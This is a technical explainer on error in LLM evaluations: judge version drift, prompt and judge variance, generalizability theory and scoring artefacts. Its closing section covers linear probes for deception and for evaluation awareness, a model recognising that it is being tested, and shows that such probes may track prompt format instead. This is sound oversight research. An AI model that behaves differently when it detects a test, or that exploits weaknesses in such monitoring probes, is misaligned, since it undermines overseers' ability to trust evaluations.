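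Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the newer version graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. One provider withdrew a judge during the study, so keeping an old version for consistency is not always possible.

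Newer judges are not reliably stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judges on research proposals that did not change. They distinguish three kinds of change, which need different responses:

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harshness | Scores shift, but the order stays | Recalibrate |
| Order | Proposals change places more than in a repeat run | Grade everything again with one judge |
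| Resolution | Most proposals get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to its scores could not recover the old scores. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its defect counts still separated good proposals from bad, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the failure.

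Rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs can reveal such changes. Because the outputs and their labels stay the same, a systematic shift in the scores must come from the judge or its settings. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. But even a varied set can give the wrong size for a shift. Zhang and Yang's 48 test proposals included clean, flawed and ordinary ones, yet they overstated how much harsher the new Gemma judge was, at 0.30 standard deviations against 0.11 on the wider pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the test proposals understated how much harsher the new judge was, at 0.45 standard deviations against 0.73 on the wider pool.

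A provider may also update a judge without announcing it, so teams that monitor a live product need to repeat the check. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) simulated this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of answers. With 200 labelled outputs and one rescored for every five new answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 labelled outputs and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in 7% of runs. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 83% of runs with the larger set.

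Yitao Li found that repeating a standard significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The study's monitor accumulates evidence in a way that limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, however many times the team checks. It raised a false alarm in 3% of streams.

A judge's stable results on old outputs don't show how often it errs on a new model's outputs. Jiapeng Li points out that a judge can give the same verdict on every stored answer and still accept more of the new model's mistakes. Detecting this requires fresh labels on the new model's outputs.

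## Measuring how far prompts, judges and settings move a score

Even with a perfect judge, a model's score depends on choices that the evaluator could reasonably have made differently, such as how to word the prompt, how long the model may think and which software runs the test. Evaluators can measure the effect of these choices by varying them. Whether that effect counts as error depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate.

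### What the score is supposed to estimate

Suppose a model answers 78%, 80% and 85% of questions correctly under three reasonable wordings of the same instructions. These results answer four different questions:

| Question | Answer | Role of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do with wording A, which our product uses? | 78% | A fixed condition of the test |
| How well does it do on average across reasonable wordings? | 81% | A source of error |
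| How well can it do with a good prompt? | 85% or more | Most wordings understate the answer |
| How much does the wording matter? | A range of 7 points | The property being measured |

A company that always uses the same prompt template has no reason to average over others. A claim that a model is good at arithmetic is usually about its average score across templates. For dangerous capabilities, the best obtainable score is often more relevant, because someone who wants the capability can try many prompts. An evaluator looking for the best prompt should choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another, or lucky answers will inflate the result.

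The questions can likewise be treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger set, which is NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 1,000 questions, so the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.12 comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.04 from the model answering the same question inconsistently. For benchmark accuracy, only the 0.04 counts, and the standard error is 0.6 points. For generalized accuracy, the full 0.16 counts, and the standard error is 1.3 points. Asking each question ten times reduces the standard error to 0.2 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 1.1 for generalized accuracy.

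This split differs between tasks. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has questions about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether arguments are valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently when it was repeated, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. New questions would therefore help more on the penguin task, and repeated answers more on the logic task. Keller and colleagues estimate such splits with generalized linear mixed models, which fit a difficulty for every question and an ability for every AI model. These mixed models usually give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data.

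### How a single prompt can dominate the error

Suppose the estimand is average accuracy across reasonable wordings and the wider universe of questions. The variance of a single result is again 0.16, and changing the wording moves the model's overall accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 0.0009. With 1,000 questions and one prompt, the variance of the score is

0.16/1,000 + 0.0009 = 0.00106

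and its square root is 3.3 points. The usual formula has only the first term, so the evaluator reports 1.3.

| Design | Answers needed | Reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one prompt | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, ten prompts | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

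Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the error, because they all share the same prompt. A nominal 95% interval contains the true average about 55% of the time with 1,000 questions and about 20% with 10,000.

An evaluator can use ten prompts without collecting more answers by splitting the 1,000 questions at random into ten groups of 100 and using a different prompt for each group. Asking every question with all ten prompts would reduce the error slightly further, because it also averages out some of the inconsistency in individual answers, but it would take 10,000 answers instead of 1,000.

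A prompt's wording adds error to a comparison between two models only if it affects them differently. If a prompt raises both scores by three points, the difference stays the same. If each model's score also shifts independently with the wording, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison under one prompt has a standard error of 2.8 points from this source alone. Averaging over ten prompts reduces it to 0.9.

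### Generalizability theory

The 3-point figure has to come from somewhere. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, is a method for estimating it along with the effects of other choices:

1. List the facets, meaning the features of the test that could have been different, such as questions, prompts, judges and repeated runs.
2. Decide which facets are random and which are fixed. A random facet stands for a larger universe, such as all reasonable wordings. A fixed facet includes only the versions that the evaluator actually used.
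3. Run a small crossed pilot, in which every question appears with every prompt and every judge, preferably several times.
4. Estimate how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes. These amounts are the variance components.
5. Use the components to calculate the error of other possible designs, and choose one.

Step 4 subtracts the noise from the observed variance. Suppose a pilot tests a model on the same 200 questions under each of ten prompts, and the ten average scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Question difficulty can't explain the differences, because every prompt had the same questions. But some questions will happen to go better under one prompt than another. If this leftover variance is 0.05 per answer, it adds 0.05/200 = 0.00025 to the variance of the averages. The observed variance is 0.034² ≈ 0.00116, so about 0.0009 remains for the prompts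 themselves, which is a standard deviation of 3 points.

The leftover variance may come from an interaction between questions and prompts, where a model reliably fails certain questions under certain wordings, or from the model answering inconsistently. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, one answer per combination isn't enough to tell these apart, so each combination has to be run repeatedly.

For step 5, the evaluator divides each component by the number of versions of every facet in it. With *n* for these numbers and σ² for the components, the variance of an average score is

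σ²(question)/*n*(questions) + σ²(prompt)/*n*(prompts) + σ²(judge)/*n*(judges) + σ²(question × judge)/[*n*(questions) × *n*(judges)] + …

and so on for the other combinations. More questions therefore shrink a disagreement between judges about particular questions, but not a judge's general leniency.

### A crossed design with prompts, judges and runs

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through a full example with simulated data. Three LLM judges grade the appropriateness of 120 requests written by English learners, using a 0–5 scale. Each judge grades every request five times with each of four versions of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 grades. The aim is to tell better requests from worse ones, so real differences between requests are the signal.

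| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Judges' general harshness | 0.077 |
| Prompts' general harshness | 0.053 |
| Judges × prompts | 0.009 |
| Judges × requests | 0.154 |
| Prompts × requests | 0.052 |
| Judges × prompts × requests | 0.072 |
| Repeated runs and other noise | 0.108 |

A common check is to run one judge with one prompt several times and see whether the grades agree. Here the typical agreement is 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which looks excellent. But the judge's quirks are the same in every run, so this check counts them as signal. The generalizability coefficient counts them as error. It is the signal variance divided by the signal variance plus any error that can change the order of the requests. For one judge, one prompt and one run it is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. (General harshness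 is left out because it moves all requests equally. If the grades themselves matter, as with a pass mark, it belongs in the error and the figure drops to 0.67.)

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Grades per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeating runs helps least because it reduces only the last component of the error. Two prompts with two judges work better than four prompts with one judge, at the same cost, because the largest error is disagreement between judges about which requests are better.

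Treating the three judges as fixed raises the last coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The data are the same, but the higher coefficient applies only to grades from these three judges, and another judge might grade differently.

Pilots with few prompts or judges give very rough estimates. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance in judges' harshness runs from 0.02 to 4.1 because there were only three judges. In the earlier example, an estimated prompt standard deviation of 3 points would have an interval of about 2.1 to 5.5 with ten prompts, but 1.6 to 19 with three. Prompts are easy to add, so Kishore recommends six to ten. The wordings should differ in ways that don't matter to the task, such as the order of the grade descriptions. They shouldn't add a criterion, which would create a different test, or be so similar that the pilot understates how much wording matters.

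Reliable judges can still give wrong grades. Kishore built a preference for long requests into all three simulated judges. Their average grade still had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human grade, and the length preference increased the apparent signal. The preference showed up only when Kishore compared the judges' grades with the human ones and found that the gap grew with request length. Calibration against trusted labels is therefore still necessary.

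### When the judge or the rubric is the limit

If the aim is to rank AI systems instead of single responses, the signal is the real difference between systems. The ceiling on reliability that Anand found for a single judge is then

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

where σ²(system × judge) is the variance from the judge's partiality to particular systems. If the two variances are 0.08 and 0.02, for example, the ceiling is 0.80 with one judge and 0.89 with two.

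Changing the rubric can raise the ceiling more cheaply than adding judges. Anand first graded MT-Bench answers with a generic 0–5 rubric, then with the benchmark's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and includes reference answers for some categories. On matched data, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two responses is better raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

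The components also give the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect. With the generic rubric, 30 MT-Bench questions and one judge, Anand calculated this as 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale, or 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80 questions. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the published work, because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge and the benchmark's own template is more precise than the generic rubric.

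### Total evaluation error on safety and knowledge tests

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to whole evaluations under the name Total Evaluation Error. In one test, Messing gave 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate to each of four models and kept 141 responses after dropping three refusals. Three LLM judges each marked every response safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five versions of the judging instructions and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

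Disagreement between judges about which responses were safe was the largest component, accounting for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%. Most responses were clearly safe, and the disagreement came from a small group of borderline cases. Weak judges don't explain the disagreement, because its share of the variance rose to 60.6% when Messing used three leading models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

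These shares describe the sources of variation in single verdicts. The sources of error in the final score differ, because disagreement about particular responses largely averages out over a long test, while a judge's general leniency does not. Messing simulated how much a developer could gain by trying several combinations of judge and prompt and reporting the best score. On the safety test, 46% of the variance that the developer could exploit came from the way prompts and judges combine, although wording hardly mattered for single verdicts.

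The worked example above has the same feature. The prompt variance of 0.0009 makes up less than 0.6% of the variance of a single answer but 85% of the variance of the 1,000-question score.

In Messing's results for MMLU, which is scored with an answer key, questions account for 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording for 0.5%. If a model is right 80% of the time, 0.5% of the variance of a single answer corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points in its overall accuracy, which is more than enough to reorder closely matched models.

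It also explains a result from Messing, who simulated how best to allocate a fixed number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Adding questions helped most at first. Once all 200 were in use, the standard single-prompt approach stopped improving, but adding prompts halved the typical error with the same number of calls.

### Cost, precision and assumptions

On AILuminate, Messing compared 360 possible designs with a baseline of 141 responses, one prompt and one judge:

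- At the same cost, using fewer responses and more judges reduced the standard error by 9%.
- Three prompts and three judges reduced it by 49%, at nine times the cost.
- Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

Messing also projects that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by 38.7%. Since doubling halves only the part of the variance that depends on the number of responses, that part must be about 77% of the total in the design Messing started from. The other 23% or so would remain however many responses the evaluator collected.

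Intervals that left out variation from prompts and judges were too narrow, to a degree that depended on the task. On the safety test, they contained the target value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's intervals. On a task in which LLMs rated political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%. On MMLU, the simpler intervals still contained the target value 93% of the time, because prompt wording had little effect on two of the three models.

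The method assumes that the pilot prompts are interchangeable draws from all reasonable prompts, that three-way interactions are negligible, and that the random effects are independent and normally distributed. In simulations that broke these assumptions in several ways, the projected error was off by at most 9%. A harder problem is that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases of one instruction. People might write more varied prompts, so Messing treats the prompt figures as lower bounds.

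Messing's method has two further limits for comparing models. It treats the judges as fixed, so its intervals do not account for how scores would change with a different judge, whereas Anand treats judges as a sample from a larger group. Messing's method also analyses the tested model and the judge separately, so it misses cases where a judge errs more on one model than on another.

Messing estimates that a small pilot of about 180 calls (30 items, two prompts and three repetitions) is enough to identify the largest component. Usable estimates of the components need at least three prompts and five repetitions, and a realistic interval also needs a second judge on some of the items.

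Averaging over configurations can make results more accurate as well as more stable. In another test, LLM judges decided which country 50 texts favoured, and Messing compared their answers with the majority vote of nine people. Single combinations of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the majority 66–84% of the time, with an average of 76.3%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement. About a quarter of the single combinations did better than that, but an evaluator without human labels can't tell which ones.

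### Why Brittlebench finds so much more prompt sensitivity

Other studies report much larger effects from prompts. Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. That figure is the gap between the best and worst formats in an extreme case, not a typical error, and such gaps grow as researchers try more formats.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks in ways that should not change the answer. They added typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted irrelevant text, and paraphrased. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in performance for most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

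These figures seem to contradict Messing's 0.5%, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Messing, MMLU | Brittlebench |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Paraphrased instructions | Typos, padding, added text and paraphrases |
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 | Six Llama and Qwen models with 4–70 billion parameters, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Variance being divided | Answers across questions, prompts and models | One model's right and wrong answers |
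| What counts as the prompt's share | Shifts in overall accuracy | Any change in the result for the same question |

The last row matters most. If a typo makes a model miss one question and get another right, its score stays the same, but both changes count towards Brittlebench's share. The share also includes ordinary randomness because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe it as an upper bound.

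Shifts in overall accuracy can account for only a small part of that half. If a model is right half the time, the variance of a single answer is 0.25. Even if its accuracy varied across the altered versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a variance of 0.01, or 4% of the total. The rest must come from individual questions changing from right to wrong or back. These changes matter to a user who needs one correct answer, but they mostly cancel in a score. If they accounted for half of a variance of 0.16 and were independent across questions, they would by themselves produce a standard error of only 0.9 points on a 1,000-question test, and the usual formula already includes them.

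Brittlebench did also find drops in overall accuracy, and they depended heavily on the kind of change. For each model and benchmark, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful version in each group. These are the average drops over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
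| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases, the kind of change that Messing tested, had little effect on any of these models except GPT-5, so the studies disagree less than the headline figures suggest. Whether the other drops are errors again depends on the estimand. A drop caused by typos is an error if the goal is to measure how much physics a model has learned, but it is part of the model's performance for a company whose customers type on their phones.

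Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two nearly tied models swapped places, and repeating the same test would also have caused some swaps. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the ranking changes came from the prompts.

### Prompt sensitivity or rigid scoring?

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how evaluators score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results in two ways. The first used conventional methods, which were text matching for open questions and likelihood scoring for multiple-choice ones. Likelihood scoring picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a written answer. The second used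 an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

The difference was sometimes enormous. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that the order never changes:

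| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is the exception because its conventional scorer already accepts equivalent forms of a correct answer. A good rule-based scorer can therefore be as stable as a judge.

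Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average scores on these tests. But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, they changed both the form of the answer and the way it was graded, since the judge read a written answer and likelihood scoring did not. Part of the improvement may come from letting the models write their answers rather than from more flexible grading.

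Individual answers also remained less stable than the averages. People checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result every time, but on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder, only 52% did. Across all six benchmarks, 73% did, so more than a quarter were right under some templates and wrong under others. This fits the explanation for Brittlebench's high share, that many answers can change while the average barely moves.

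Before estimating variance components, an evaluator should read some of the outputs that the scorer marked wrong. If the scorer rejects correct answers, fixing it is better than averaging over its mistakes.

A model can also be sensitive to a prompt change that leaves its answer the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, hid different combinations of words in a question and measured how each combination affected the probability of the right answer. After trivial changes to the template, 60–80% of the important combinations had a clearly different effect, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Across 50 open models, sensitivity by this measure was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. The measure may help predict which models will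 be fragile, but a change that never affects an answer adds no error to an accuracy score.

### Measuring the consistency of a judge's grades

Graded scores need a slightly different approach, because a change of prompt may affect where a judge draws the line between two grades. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing in which every response has an underlying quality θ. The probability that the judge gives it at least grade *k* is

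1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β*ₖ*)])

where β*ₖ* is the quality at which the judge gives grade *k* or higher half of the time, and α is how sharply the judge separates responses around that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but the quality of the responses stays the same. Suppose α is 2 and a response has quality 0.75. If a typo in the instructions raises the threshold for a 4 from 0.5 to 1.0, the chance of at least a 4 falls from 62% to 38%.

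Choi and colleagues compare the original instructions with versions that contain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. To assess consistency, they measure how much quality varies among responses with the same grade and whether this spread changes between versions. They accept a relative variation below 0.1. A second measure is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty. This share should exceed 0.7.

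No judge was consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o's variation was 0.05 for the relevance of summaries and 0.29 for their coherence, while Gemini 2.5's was 0.25 and 0.09. Evaluators should therefore test a judge separately on each criterion. All seven judges fell below 0.7 on the second measure when grading whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Choi and colleagues interpret low values as a basic weakness of the judge, but this criterion allowed only two grades, which gives the model little information about quality.

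The consistency measure can also miss the effect of a prompt that makes the judge a little harsher on everything, because the spread within each grade can stay almost the same. Evaluators should therefore compare average grades as well.

### Harnesses, token budgets and infrastructure

Some of the largest effects come from parts of the test that evaluators rarely think of as choices, such as the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, including its reasoning. Anand gave some judges budgets large enough for a score but not for the reasoning before it, and they returned empty replies. In the test with MT-Bench's own template, one judge did this so often that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of 50 questions. Missing replies can also bias a score if they are more common for long or difficult answers, so evaluators should report how many replies were missing.

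Anand's repeated runs had a different fault. The service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies, so 99.8% of the repeats initially returned an exact copy of an earlier answer. This made every judge look perfectly consistent, with an estimated noise of zero. Anand noticed only because each copy had the same identifier as the original reply.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a test fully repeatable. At this setting a model always picks the most probable next token, but small numerical differences between computers can change which token that is. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which such differences moved results by up to nine percentage points. ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware as a source of variation, along with randomness in the environments where AI agents work. Even when a low temperature makes runs agree,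 it only hides one source of error. Kishore points out that the effects of the prompt and the choice of judge remain.

For agents, the harness is another facet. This is the software that gives a model its tools, carries out its commands, manages its memory and decides when to stop. A harness may suit one model better than another, as in this invented example:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
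|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Model B | 55% | 58% | 56.5% |

Model A leads by five points in one harness and trails by six in the other. More tasks would make both results more precise, but the conflict would remain. If a company sells model A together with harness 1, the system being tested is the combination, and 60% is the right figure. If the claim is about the models themselves, the evaluator has to run every model in each of several harnesses, as with prompts, and report how much the gap between the models changes.

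Some of these effects come from faults that should be repaired rather than included in a variance estimate. The benchmark software that cut off Qwen3.6 at the first line break is an example. Treating the faulty and repaired versions as equally reasonable settings would have produced a very wide interval around a meaningless average. The evaluator should first remove settings that stop the model from answering, then estimate the variation among the rest. The choice of which settings to remove should depend on whether they work as intended, not on the scores they give. Otherwise, the evaluator could make a result look stable by discarding inconvenient runs.

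## Checking what a linear probe responds to

A person can check an LLM judge's verdict by reading the response it graded, but can't check a linear probe's score by reading its input activations, which have no obvious meaning. A probe that detects deception and a probe that detects roleplay might give the same scores on every example an evaluator has, so the evaluator has to run experiments to find out what a probe responds to.

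### Two ways to build a probe

Both common methods start from two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. Researchers run the model on each set and record its activations *h* at one layer, a stage in the network's computation.

Logistic regression searches for the weights *w* and constant *b* that best separate the two sets in the formula

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w* · *h* + *b*)])

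where *w* · *h* is the weighted sum of the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built deception probes this way. They gave the model the same factual statements as its own replies under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learned to tell which prompt came before the statement.

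The second method subtracts one average from the other:

direction = average *h* on the first set − average *h* on the second set

A new prompt's score is the weighted sum of its activations, with the probe's direction as the weights. The method needs very little data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. The model was told in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

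The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the prompts in one set are also longer and more formal, the direction includes length and formality. Logistic regression can use the same differences. Suppose every test question in the first set has four answer options and no user request in the second set has any. A probe that detects answer options will classify both sets perfectly, as well as new prompts from the same sources. High accuracy therefore shows only that something correlated with the label can be read from the activations.

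### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculated

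selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can learn almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

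*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because activations that identify each word make random labels easier to learn. The 2022 paper's method scored 74% on a control task with random labels, which would make it the least selective method compared, but a different test had indicated the opposite.

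Selectivity doesn't detect confounding, which is a bigger limitation for safety probes. A linear probe that responds to answer options does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it looks highly selective. The control labels have to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from one point in a model's reasoning will let the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by 0.26–0.28 AUC on average, so they had learned more than position.

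Difference-of-means probes need different controls. Researchers usually build the direction from one small set of prompts and score it on another without further fitting, so the probe cannot memorise the second set's labels. They can still vary the choice of prompts. When two collections of items define the property, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires two controls, randomised labels and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the collections.

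### Does the probe detect tests or test formats?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a good case for these checks because tests usually look different from ordinary use, and a probe may respond only to that difference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These baselines don't rule out the possibility that the probes respond to the multiple-choice format.

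To test whether a linear probe responds to a prompt's context (test or deployment) or its format (benchmark or conversational), Devbunova (2026) varied the two separately in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. The benchmark-format tests were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the conversational tests were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them as benchmark questions.

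The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT prompts, matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
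| MuTual first lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responds to format rather than formal wording. When DeepSeek rewrote ShareGPT prompts in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluations. Some early rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%.

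The 94.5% may not be entirely error. A user's question with four answer options also looks like a test to a person, so a model that recognises tests might reasonably treat it as one. The label records where the question came from, which the model may have no way of knowing.

The paired probe's success has a more serious problem. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same four groups, and every source had only one label. Text from the three benchmarks and MuTual always counted as evaluation, and text from ShareGPT always counted as deployment. A probe that recognised ShareGPT's typical subjects could therefore pass without any notion of testing. It had other possible cues as well:

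- DeepSeek rewrote only deployment prompts, so traces of its style would mark a benchmark-format question as deployment.
- MuTual's first lines are shorter than the ShareGPT prompts, because the length matching did not cover them.
- An opening line of dialogue gives little sign of being a test, yet the probe labelled 100% of them as evaluations.

In the only results on new sources, neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. So there is no evidence that the paired probe detects tests from sources it wasn't trained on. This doesn't prove that the probe recognises sources, though, since harmful requests can look like those of a real user. A better test would be to have DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions too, and to keep whole sources out of training.

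In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's four groups were evaluations. The best result in 32 runs was an AUC of 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491. Either the model represents the distinction but cannot report it, or the paired probe responds to something else.

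### One method with opposite conclusions

Studies disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that it increases predictably across 15 open models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no steady increase in two model families, and in some cases a decline. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that the choice of prompts can produce either result.

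Noël wrote six introductions that told the model it was being evaluated and six that told it that it was deployed, then placed them around identical tasks. Each of the 36 combinations gives a difference-of-means direction. The score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUC of 0.7 or 0.3 at the best layer. These are the scores for four Qwen2.5 models under three of the combinations, all with the same evaluation introduction:

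| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation over four models could easily be noise, but when Noël split the test prompts in half and recalculated the trends for each half, the results agreed well, with a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had both positive and negative correlations.

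Noël then used generalizability theory to divide up the variance in the scores. Only 0.8% belonged to the model. Much of the rest came from interactions between models and framings, meaning that different framings put the models in a different order. With *k* framings and *n* blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/*k* + σ²(model × item)/*n* + σ²(rest)/(*k* × *n*)]

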